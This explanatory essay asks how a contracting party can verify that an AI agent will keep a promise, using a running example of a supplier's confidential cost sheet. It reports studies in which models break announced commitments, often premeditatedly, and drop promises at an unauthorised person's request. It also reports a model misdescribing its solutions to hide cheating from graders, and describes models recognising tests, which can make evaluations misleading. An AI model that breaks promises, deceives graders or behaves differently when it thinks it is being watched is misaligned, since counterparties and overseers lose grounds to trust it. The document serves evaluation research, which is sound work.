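# How a contracting party can verify that an AI system has taken on a commitment

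## The counterparty's problem and the two places a commitment can be kept

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can send documents, place orders and make payments for the person or firm that runs it. Agents sometimes make promises to outsiders. Verifying one means finding out whether anything in the model, its stored notes or the software around it will make the system keep the promise. The outsider usually has little access to any of these.

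Take a supplier of machine parts that is negotiating with a manufacturer whose purchasing runs through an AI agent. To justify its price, the supplier is willing to show its cost sheet, the internal document that lists what it pays for materials and labour and how much margin it adds. A competitor with the sheet could undercut the supplier line by line, and other customers could use it to bargain their own prices down. So the supplier asks for two promises first, and the agent gives them:

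- Clause A: the agent will reveal the sheet to nobody for 90 days.
- Clause B: the agent will order 1,000 units by 30 June and pay for them on delivery.

The supplier now has to decide whether to send the sheet. It is the counterparty, the party that receives the promise and decides whether to rely on it. A counterparty can also be a person or another AI system. The promising system is the model, instructions, tools and memory that together produce the agent's conduct. Two organisations are usually involved in providing it. The developer trained the model and holds its weights, the numbers that training produced. The operator, here the manufacturer, runs the system and controls its instructions, tools and memory. The verifier is whoever examines the evidence, either the supplier or someone it trusts.

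Clause A is a prohibition that has to hold at every moment for 90 days. A single breach breaks it permanently, and the supplier may never find out. Clause B requires an order and a payment, and the supplier will know by 1 July whether the order came.

Promises between firms are credible largely because of contract law. A company that may have to pay compensation for breaking a contract has a reason to keep it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, explain why this works poorly for AI agents. The law does not generally recognise the agent as a person that must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may remain liable. Even a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care about breaking it. The supplier could sue the manufacturer, but damages would not undo the disclosure of a cost sheet to a competitor. They write that training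 can make an agent more likely to comply but does not guarantee that it will respect a given agreement.

An agent's statement that it will do something is weak evidence that it will. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six standard games, such as fishing from a shared lake or paying into a common pot. Each model saw an action announced in its name, saw what the other players had announced, and then chose privately what to do. On average, the choice departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and the model's written reasoning usually showed no awareness that it was breaking a promise. The researchers assigned the announcements themselves, each game lasted one round, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often a purchasing agent would let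 a supplier down, but it does show that a counterparty can infer little from an announcement alone.

### Weights, context, memory and software

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use and shape how it responds to text. The text the model receives at any one step is its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. The context window is the limit on how much text the context can hold.

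The model runs inside ordinary software, which assembles the context, carries out the actions the model requests and decides when the model runs. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow will not run again until that person writes, unless the software is set up to run it. The software may also maintain an external memory, a set of files or a database from which it can later put text back into the context. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, similarly divides the memory of language models into what the weights encode, what the context window holds and what is kept in outside storage.

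The promise to the supplier starts out as a line of conversation in the context, but it cannot safely stay there for 90 days. Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool* includes an instruction that its Claude models receive when they have a memory, which tells them to assume that their context "might be reset at any moment". When a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, a process called compaction can also replace the older part with a summary. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that such summaries inevitably lose details that cannot be recovered, and "for 90 days" is the kind of detail that could be lost. Another Anthropic feature automatically clears old tool results from the window, so if the agent used a tool to fetch the email containing the supplier's terms, those could go too. A bigger window does not solve this because,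 according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), it enlarges the working space without providing storage that persists from one session to the next.

That leaves two places where a promise can last: the weights and an outside record.

A weight-held commitment is a disposition to keep a promise, trained into the model's parameters, so the system has nothing to look up. A developer might train in a general tendency to keep confidences or honour earlier agreements. Putting clause A itself into the weights is also possible in principle. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu et al., 2026) surveys the available methods, which include further training, small add-on sets of weights called adapters, and direct editing of the weights. This would be an odd way to treat one cost sheet, because the promise would have to be removed on day 91, and information in the weights is hard to locate and may need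 fresh editing or retraining to remove. In practice, the weights are more likely to hold the general habit, while the particulars (which sheet, until when, how many units) are stored elsewhere.

A record-held commitment is a promise written in memory or a log outside the model, which the system must read to act on it. Anthropic's documentation describes how this works. The model issues a request, for instance to create a file with a certain name and text, and the operator's application, not the model, carries it out on storage that the operator controls. In a later conversation, the model requests a listing of its memory directory before it starts work, then requests a file from the list, and the application adds the file's text to the context. For clause A to have any effect in week ten, the file must still exist, the application must use the same storage as before, and the model must open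 the right file and act on what it reads.

Ordinary events can break that chain. The model can ask to edit, rename or delete its own files. Anthropic also sensibly advises operators to periodically delete memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time, which would include a confidentiality note that no task had used since the day of the deal. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted version that keeps a detailed audit log of which agent and session produced each memory. The customer who runs the agents can also roll a memory back to an earlier version or redact content from its history. The log gives the operator good evidence about its agents, but the supplier also needs evidence about the operator, who can redact that history.

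External stores and model weights have complementary strengths as places to keep a commitment. Han and colleagues rate external stores highest for tracing where an item came from, who may see it and when someone deleted it, and they rate the weights lowest for audit and deletion. However, a file has no effect until the system reads it, whereas a trained disposition can affect behaviour without being looked up. A manufacturer that rents its model cannot alter the weights, the developer may never see the file containing clause A, and the supplier controls neither the weights nor the file.

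### Five questions for any check

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches the agent's own model. By this definition, sincerity is not enough, and an honest agent that cannot show its honesty will not get the supplier's cost sheet. Theories differ on what it means for a machine to be committed at all, but a supplier who wants to predict accurately what the purchasing agent will do has five things to find out.

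1. Does the commitment exist? "Agreed, I have made a note of that" is only text. There may be no note, and no trained habit of honouring one.

2. What are its terms? A note that reads "treat supplier pricing as confidential" has lost the 90 days. It also leaves open whether the manufacturer's own engineers count as "nobody", or a second AI agent in its finance department. Strict enforcement is no cure for bad drafting, as Ciliberto and colleagues warn: it cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing.

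3. Is the system that the verifier checked the one that will act? The same model may behave differently with other instructions or other tools. It is not even settled what the promising party is. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a note from a research organisation, lists as candidates the weights, a single running copy with its particular prompt, and a larger system made up of many copies. For the supplier the sensible unit is the whole promising system, since a leak from any part of it does the same damage.

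4. Does the commitment govern conduct? An agent with no occasion to show the sheet to anyone will keep clause A by accident. The promise starts to matter when a rival supplier asks what others charge, or when a cheaper offer arrives in the middle of June. Han and colleagues ask a similar question about memory in general: whether the system merely recalls an item, or whether the item changes what the system does.

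5. Will it last? Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A notice issued on the day the supplier sends the sheet could therefore remove the model with a month of clause A still to run. The operator can hand the record on to the next model. A disposition in the old weights does not pass over with it, and the supplier would have to ask again whether the system it checked is the one now acting.

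Good evidence on one point can leave the others unresolved. A copy of the agent's memory file may fully establish the terms of clause A without showing whether the model ever opens the file. Inspecting the model's internals also has limits. Leskelä doubts that being able to interpret an agent's decisions makes its conduct in a particular bargain predictable, and adds that an agent could have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection began. For example, the manufacturer's agent might pass every examination even though a copy of the sheet is already in a shared folder.

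### Before and after, kernel and context

A verifier can check a promise before or after performance, and the better time depends on the clause. A check afterwards helps only to the extent that someone can still act on the result. For clause B, such a check is easy and nearly conclusive, because the supplier can look in its books to see whether the order arrived by 30 June. If it didn't, the supplier can still sell the units elsewhere or pursue the manufacturer. For clause A, a check afterwards helps very little, because a leak may leave no trace that the supplier can see, and discovering it late doesn't undo it.

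Clause A therefore requires either evidence in advance or a mechanism that stops a leak when the agent attempts it. Ciliberto and colleagues propose such a mechanism, software that blocks an action unless the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the contract. The software checks each action before it is carried out, but after the deal has been made.

Every check moves trust from one place to another, and some trust is left over at the end. Suppose the supplier receives a digitally signed copy of the agent's record of clause A. If anyone alters the text afterwards, the signature will no longer match. The mechanism that does the checking is the kernel, in this case the signature scheme and the software that runs it. What a valid signature is worth to the supplier depends on the context, meaning everything else that has to be true for the result to bear on the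 promise. The purchasing agent has to consult this record. No other agent at the manufacturer may hold the sheet without the promise attached, and no curious employee may be able to open it. (Context in this sense has nothing to do with a model's context window.)

A kernel is easier to trust than its context because a verifier can inspect it, test it against a specification and let others repeat the test. Confidence in the context comes from looser sources, such as past dealings, a firm's reputation and the courts. The parties to a proof-carrying contract have to trust a small proof checker, the open software around it, and a set of descriptions of what the agent's tools do in the world. The checker and the software belong to the kernel, and the descriptions belong to the context. If the tool for sending an order also copied the message to an address missing from its description, a flawless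 proof would not keep the cost sheet secret. Clause B needs little context, since an order either arrives or does not, but Clause A needs a great deal because it covers every route by which a document can leave a company.

Most work on verification for AI concerns the safety of a system or its outputs. As of 2026, little or no work addresses how to verify precommitments made by AI systems, that is, promises meant to bind their own later choices. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* comes close to the subject but avoids its hardest part by design, since the mechanism checks the agent's actions and not its internals. Forethought's draft policy addresses the reverse problem of how a company could make its promises believable to an AI system when the company has selected nearly all the information that the system has ever seen.

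### When relying pays

How good the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Let G be the supplier's gain if the agent keeps its promise, L the loss if the agent breaks it, and p the probability that the agent keeps it. A supplier that declines the deal gains and loses nothing. A supplier that relies on the promise can expect, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L,

and this is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

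If the order would bring a profit of 50,000 euros and a breach would cost 450,000, the threshold is 450,000 / 500,000, or 90%. A supplier who relies on the commitment loses an average of 50,000 euros when the probability that it will be kept is 80%, and gains an average of 25,000 when it is 95%. The same threshold determines how many test runs without a breach a verifier would want to see.

The 90% standard applies to the whole promise, so each clause needs a higher level of confidence. If the two clauses fail independently, 95% confidence in each gives a little over 90% for both, and 94% in each falls short. This calculation sets too high a standard for clause B, because a missed order without a leak would cost the supplier much less than 450,000 euros. A fuller calculation would use a separate loss for each clause.

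Evidence helps the supplier judge whether p is high enough. The supplier can also reduce L, its loss from a breach. If it could count on recovering 250,000 euros from the manufacturer after a breach, L would fall to 200,000 euros and the threshold for p to 80%. Blanking out the most sensitive lines of the sheet would also lower both.

Checking also costs money, which reduces the gain from the deal. At 95% confidence the supplier expects to make 25,000 euros, so a 30,000-euro audit would turn that into an expected loss. Leskelä describes the same problem on a larger scale. An arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the parties, would verify their commitments without punishing breaches. The gains from the extra trade would have to exceed the cost of running it, and Leskelä is not sure that they would. The cost to each counterparty falls when many can share one check. Ciliberto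 and colleagues present this as an advantage of their mechanism. Its assumptions do not concern the agent, so one justification of the system can serve for every agent that runs under the same conditions.

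## What it means for an AI system to have taken on a commitment

Before paying for a check, the supplier needs to know what the check should find, and that depends on what a commitment is. Some researchers treat it as a state of the agent, some as a relation between the agent and whoever received the promise, and some as a program that the other side can read. The definition determines whether the supplier should test the purchasing agent, file its signed message or ask for source code, and who has broken a promise if the cost sheet leaks.

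### A goal that the agent keeps

A runner can be committed to finishing a marathon without having promised it to anybody. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines this sense of the word precisely enough to serve as a specification for artificial agents. In its theory, an agent is committed to a goal if it may drop the goal only under certain conditions. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes the strictest case as fanatical commitment, in which the agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. A relativized commitment also lapses when the agent stops believing in some further condition, such as its original reason for adopting the goal.

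Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to get through 90 days without revealing the sheet. If the agent is fanatically committed, a tempting offer from a rival in week three is no reason to give up the goal. But if the agent believes a false rumour that the sheet has already leaked, it could stop guarding its copy, because it would think success was impossible. If the commitment is relative to getting a good price, it may end on the day the two firms settle the price. In each case, when the commitment ends depends on the agent's own beliefs, and neither the supplier nor anyone else has to release the agent or even be told.

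To verify a commitment of this kind, the supplier would have to find out what goals the agent has and what would make it abandon them. The supplier could tempt the agent to break the commitment and see whether it does, or have someone examine the model's internals. A signed message would be only weak evidence that the agent has the goal.

### Singh's objection and the public account

In the 1990s, designers used this theory in proposed standards for agent communication languages. Such a language is a set of message types with agreed meanings, which lets agents from different firms deal with one another. Two prominent examples were KQML and the language of FIPA, a standards body for software agents. Their designers defined messages by what the sender believes and intends, so an agent uses "inform" properly only if it believes what it is telling the other agent. Neither had a message type for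 promising.

Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody outside the agent could check such meanings. Verifying a belief or an intention requires access to the agent's construction, which a competitor will not grant. Even full access would not be enough, because the theories of the time did not establish which beliefs and intentions an agent with a given construction has. Singh also thought the definitions misdescribed communication. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to the buyer's card, whatever the person intended.

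Singh's remedy was to define messages by the public commitments they create. A promise commits its maker, the debtor, to the party who received it, the creditor. Anyone who can see the messages can list these commitments and compare them with what the agents later do.

Tang and colleagues, drawing on Singh and on later work by Fornara and Colombetti, write a commitment as a list of six elements, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time δ, unless a release ρ ends the debt. For clause A, the list looks like this:

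| Element | Clause A |
|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | The purchasing agent, or the manufacturer behind it |
| Creditor (y) | The supplier |
| Condition (φ) | The supplier has sent the cost sheet |
| Action (α) | Reveal the sheet to nobody |
| Release (ρ) | The supplier, or someone it names, cancels the promise |
| Deadline (δ) | The end of day 90 |

Clause B needs two lists, since the duty to pay has a condition of its own, the delivery of the units.

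It is easy to overlook who can release an AI system from a commitment. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, hold that only the creditor, someone the creditor names, or someone the operator's policy authorises can cancel a promise. The manufacturer writes that policy and could authorise its own sales director to cancel clause A, so the supplier should make sure the terms rule this out.

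Wei and colleagues also tested whether models respect the rule. An assistant in a company chat channel promised one employee to do something later, such as booking a room, and a further message then told it not to. With no policy on cancellations, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, when a colleague who had no right to cancel it directly told them to. Both models consulted the creditor much more often when given a paragraph stating who could cancel. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake, and in 69% of runs without the policy it carried out the promise after the creditor had directly cancelled it. The smaller model kept pursuing a goal after the debt had ended, while the larger models gave up the goal with the debt still outstanding, so a verifier cannot infer from an agent's goal that the debt exists, or from the debt that the agent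 has the goal.

### Whether a signature is enough

If signing is committing, the supplier can verify that clause A exists by reading one message and checking who sent it, and only performance remains in doubt. This makes the supplier's first question almost too easy to answer, because an agent can sign without intending to perform. In Shi and colleagues' games, public announcements were a poor guide to conduct.

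In the philosopher John Searle's analysis of promising, from the 1960s, a promise without defects has to meet several conditions. Among them, the speaker must intend to do what it promises (the sincerity condition) and be able to do it (the ability condition). A chatbot that promises a reminder when nothing will run it at that hour fails the ability condition. A purchasing agent with no disposition to keep clause A fails the sincerity condition, so its promise is defective from the start, before any leak.

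A defective promise is still a promise, though. Searle counted insincere promises as promises, on the ground that the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention. Singh's formal definition has a similar structure. Write C(x, y, q) for "x is committed to y that q is true", and let p be the content of the promise, which for clause A is "90 days have passed and nobody has seen the sheet". Promising p then creates three commitments:

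- C(x, y, RFp): p will come about. R picks out the course of events that actually happens, and F means "at some point".
- C(x, y, xIFp): the debtor intends p to come about.
- C(x, G, promise(x, y, p) ⇒ RFp): the debtor can make its promise come true. It owes this assurance to G, the group or institution within which the parties deal.

An agent that signs clause A without intending to keep it has therefore created a commitment and already broken part of it, but the supplier cannot see the breach. Singh accepts that an observer can only infer an agent's intentions from its other messages and actions, and cannot do so reliably without strong assumptions about how the agent is designed. Adding sincerity to the public account brings back the problem that led Singh to move away from mental states.

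The supplier can accept this for clause B, where performance is easy to see. For clause A, most of the risk comes from the hidden defect. An enforceable signature can reduce the loss from a breach, but it makes performance more likely only if the prospect of paying compensation makes the manufacturer more careful, or if the agent treats signed promises differently from other text.

### A program that others can read

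Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, shares the complaint about FIPA's language but still sets a condition on the agent's internal state. He observes that nobody knew how to attribute the beliefs and intentions in FIPA's language to a program, and replaces them with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program's state is its current place in the code and the contents of its memory. The program knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which its state would be the same.

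Wooldridge's language has two message types for promises. With "commit", the sender guarantees to perform an action before some condition comes true, which suits clause B. With "refrain", it guarantees not to perform an action until a condition comes true, which suits clause A. Agent i uses "refrain" correctly only if

Kᵢ(¬doᵢ(α) W φ).

Here Kᵢ means "i knows that", doᵢ(α) means that i performs α, and W means "until, or forever if the condition never comes true". For clause A, α is revealing the sheet and φ is the end of day 90.

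The example in the paper is an eight-line program that sets x to 5 and promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It then keeps adding 1 to x and makes the announcement when x reaches 7. A verifier can prove from the program's text alone that the program knew, when it made the promise, that it would keep it. This is much stronger evidence than a signature, but it requires the whole program. Even for eight lines, Wooldridge calls the proof "somewhat lengthy".

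Game theorists let the program itself serve as the promise. Their standard case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

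In a version that Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the best-known example: if the other program's code equals mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect. When both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players don't have to trust each other's intentions, because the code determines what each program will do.

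The equality test is brittle because renaming one variable turns cooperation into defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that instead search for mathematical proofs about each other. One defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit it, because it never cooperates without that proof.

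Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is generous enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "the copies cooperate". If S has a short enough proof, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the code, so it can also prove S, and the copies find that proof. By the same reasoning, two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection will both defect, although that program looks friendlier. A verifier with the complete source code of both parties can therefore still predict the outcome wrongly.

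Readable code does not guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a game with a library of eight programs and full transparency. It lists 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the full set of equilibria. Cooperation is certain in 16 of them, has a probability of 11/18 in one, and never happens in the other four.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to private information, which is closer to the supplier's problem. In their example, a country could avert a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable. The country therefore refuses inspection, and war can follow. A program that discloses the information only to a counterpart running the agreed program removes this reason to refuse. With such a program, the supplier would release its cost sheet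 only to an agent whose code kept clause A.

They add that current systems do not have this degree of transparency. The code that runs a language model is short, and it is the same whether the model keeps secrets or leaks them. The difference is in the weights, which contain no line that corresponds to clause A. A verifier with access to the weights could check whether two files are identical, so the equality test would still work between copies of one model, but this would do little to help a supplier predict what the model will do. Each run shows how the model responds to one text, whereas clause A covers every text the agent might receive in 90 days. A proof would also need a mathematical definition of revealing a cost sheet that included paraphrases and hints.

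A model can, however, write a readable program and let the program act for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models played games this way and wrote deceptive programs as well as cooperative ones. For clause B, the supplier could read a short program that places the order on a fixed date. For clause A, the program would have to control every channel through which the sheet could leave, which amounts to enforcing the promise from outside the model.

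### Who owes the promise

If a commitment is a goal, it belongs to whatever has the goal, which here is the promising system as a whole. The manufacturer does not take on the commitment merely because its agent has. If the manufacturer replaced the system in week five, the commitment would disappear without anyone having broken it. Another of the manufacturer's agents would owe the supplier nothing, even if it came across the sheet.

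On the public account, the debtor is whoever the surrounding institution treats as the debtor. Singh's theory allows a software agent to fill that role, but contract law generally looks to the people or company behind it. The agent cannot make the manufacturer a debtor just by saying so, since one agent cannot directly commit another, a rule Tang and colleagues cite from Fornara and Colombetti. The manufacturer must already have undertaken to honour what its agent signs. Singh calls this kind of commitment, which governs other commitments, a metacommitment. The supplier should ask for that undertaking along with the signature. Once it has both, the manufacturer still owes the debt even if the model is replaced.

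Commitment by program also involves the operator, but in a different way. In Tennenholtz's game, the players choose the programs and bear the results, and a player cannot swap programs after submitting one. A manufacturer that shows the supplier one program and runs another has not committed itself to anything. The supplier would therefore need evidence that the program it read is the one running, and that the manufacturer cannot replace it before day 90.

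## Testing whether the system keeps its promises

A supplier that can't read clause A in the model's weights can still use a behavioural evaluation, which judges a system only by what it does in chosen situations. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests in general check whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. For clause A, the right thing is to keep the cost sheet private. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs and knowing how many are enough.

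### Tempting the agent to leak

The verifier starts with a copy of the whole system that made the promise, including the manufacturer's instructions, tools and memory. It connects the email and file tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment from which nothing reaches the outside world. Then it loads a cost sheet with invented figures that appear nowhere else, such as 43.17 euros for a bearing, and stores clause A in the agent's memory the same way it would be stored in the real deal. If 43.17 turns up in an outgoing message, the agent has leaked data from the sheet.

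The next tests are honeypots, the term researchers use for situations built to make misconduct look easy and rewarding. In the first, a rival supplier offers to beat any price if it can see the price it has to beat. In the second, a consultant asks for the whole supplier folder to prepare a savings report. In the third, somebody in the manufacturer's finance department writes that the supplier has lifted the confidentiality. The third is included because Wei and colleagues found that models often accept a cancellation from a person with no right to give one.

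A test made up entirely of honeypots would overstate the breach rate in ordinary business, where most conversations are about routine matters such as delivery dates. To estimate how often the agent will leak in practice, the verifier has to mix routine and tempting conversations in roughly the proportions the agent will meet. The verifier should also run the same conversations with clause A removed from the agent's memory. If the agent guards the sheet equally well without the promise, the test has measured its general discretion. That may satisfy the supplier, but only a difference between the two sets of results shows that the promise affects what the agent does.

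Someone then has to count the leaks. A text search finds copied figures but misses a remark that the supplier's margin is "in the low teens", so the verifier will probably have a second language model read every transcript. If this judge catches only 80% of leaks, a clean result from 1,000 trials is about as informative as one from 800 trials with a perfect judge. Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes skimming transcripts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The model's account of its solutions made the marks look like grader errors, but a closer look showed that the account was wrong and the grader was right.

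### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent passes every trial. Let q be the probability that it leaks in any one of them. If the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly when q is large. The 95% upper bound on q is the breach rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and so

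q ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a supplier that finds no leaks in 1,000 test conversations can be 95% confident that the agent leaks in no more than about 0.3% of such conversations.

That sounds low, but the agent will have many conversations. If the 90 days contain 2,000 in which it has a chance to leak, the probability that it never does is (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰. For this to be at least 90%, q can be no higher than

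−ln(0.9) / 2,000 ≈ 0.000053,

or 5.3 leaks in 100,000 conversations. Setting 3/n equal to this rate gives n ≈ 57,000 clean trials.

Smaller tests are far from enough. A run of 1,000 clean trials cannot rule out a breach rate of 0.3%, at which the agent would have about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 2,000 conversations without a leak. Even 2,000 clean trials, one for every real conversation, establish only that the chance of a clean 90 days is at least 5%. If the agent leaks once during testing, the upper bound on the breach rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the verifier needs about 90,000 trials. Because the supplier wants 90% confidence in both clauses together, it might ask for 95% on clause A alone, which takes about 117,000 clean trials.

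These figures are cautious, because they rest on the worst breach rate that the test leaves plausible. A supplier deciding whether to rely on the promise can instead average over all possible rates. If it regards every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test, then after n clean trials the probability that the next N conversations are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

For N = 2,000, the formula gives 13% after 300 clean trials and reaches 90% at about 18,000. A supplier with good prior reason to trust the model would need fewer trials, but much of its confidence would then come from that prior reason.

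The number of occasions matters most in this calculation. To establish a 90% chance of no breach in N occasions, the cautious method requires about 28 clean trials per occasion. Clause B has essentially one occasion, the decision whether to place the order, so 29 clean trials are enough. If the manufacturer included the cost sheet in only 20 conversations, clause A would need about 570 trials instead of 57,000.

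Running the trials can be affordable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). If the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in a short conversation, each trial costs 12 cents, and 57,000 trials cost about $6,800. Agents that work through many steps reread their context at each step, so trials could realistically be five times as large. Those would cost about $34,000 in total, more than the 25,000 euros that the supplier expected to make from the deal at 95% confidence.

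Even a verifier who can pay for 57,000 trials may struggle to make them independent. If the verifier writes 57 situations and runs each one 1,000 times, and leaks depend mainly on the situation, the test is closer to 57 trials than to 57,000. The agent might still leak in about 5% of the situations that the verifier did not think of. The bound also assumes that conversations arrive at random, and a random sample of ordinary business does not cover a competitor who tries one approach after another until one gets them the cost sheet.

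### What the promise-breaking games found

In the published experiments closest to a test of clause A, researchers let models announce a move in a game and then check whether they make it. Shi and colleagues tested nine models in one-shot games with groups of three, four and five players. Each model faced every possible set of announcements. They ran each case five times and counted the most frequent choice. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of the nine fell between 54% and 68%.

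The researchers also sorted the breaches by who gained. In the public goods game, players put up to five tokens into a pot that is multiplied and shared out, so a player who announces five and contributes nothing gains at the others' expense. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. A player who says it will stay home and then goes to a nearly empty bar breaks its word without hurting anyone. In games with only two moves, models took more than 70% of their opportunities to gain by switching from the move they had announced.

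GPT-5.1 then rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements on a five-point scale. The lowest score meant that the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and the highest meant that it weighed factors such as whether anyone would notice. Shi and colleagues conclude that the breaches look more like unreflective pursuit of the payoff than deliberate deceit, because the reasoning generally stated no awareness of breaking the announcement.

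Because the researchers had assigned the announcements, a model's training on promises might not have applied to them. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having agents choose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan, including what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose its move after seeing them all. Afterwards they rated one another's trustworthiness, and the ratings went into the next round's planning. The study counted a breach as premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement.

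The three models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the lowest and highest breach rates for each, in groups where all five agents used the same model:

| Model | Lowest breach rate | Highest breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

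Claude never broke its announcement in 1,000 decisions in Weakest Link, a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member. By the rule of three, a verifier who had tested only this game would put the breach rate below about 0.3%. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody suffers, the same model broke its announcement more than half the time, so the 0.3% bound doesn't apply beyond Weakest Link to that game. Testing clause A in negotiations over steel could similarly mislead a verifier about how the system would respond to a request from the tax office.

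The rates also changed from round to round, which a short test would have missed. In the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and so have a reason to order the expensive dish, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2's rate stayed above 90% throughout that game, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma it rose from 10% to over 30% by the fifth round.

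In the conditions with the most breaches, over 90% were premeditated. Models in the one-shot study rarely mentioned that they were breaking a promise, but the different set-ups probably explain this. An agent that has to write down both its intended move and its intended announcement will record any difference between them. This suggests that a verifier could usefully extend the leak test by asking the agent for a private plan before each conversation. The plan would be only suggestive evidence, though. Shi and colleagues caution that it is itself generated text and may not reflect the process that produces the move, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma GPT-5.2 had planned just 4.5% of its breaches.

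The repeated games, like the one-shot ones, had no penalty for a breach, so these percentages don't predict how an agent will treat a contract either. The model was given its payoffs as numbers, and bluffing may be acceptable under such rules. In the Diner's Dilemma, five copies of Llama nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, and they earned higher payoffs than the GPT-5.2 groups, whose members ordered the expensive dish. Nobody sent them a confidential document because of what they said, and there was no firm that a court could hold responsible for them.

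The variation is more informative than the averages because it implies that a verifier cannot test once whether a model keeps its promises and apply the result everywhere. The mixed groups also provide a warning for a supplier that negotiates through its own AI agent. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The supplier's agent could take "we will keep this confidential" as a commitment when the manufacturer's agent did not intend it as one.

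### When the model recognises a test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. That may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. An agent that leaks only when it believes the conversation is real could pass 57,000 trials and still leak in its first week at work.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's report on its own tests of the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings of internal activity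 link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% score doesn't show whether the choice became better or worse, so it doesn't mean that 43% of good behaviour is an act. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The supplier needs to know the difference in leaks between conversations the agent takes for tests and those it takes for real ones.

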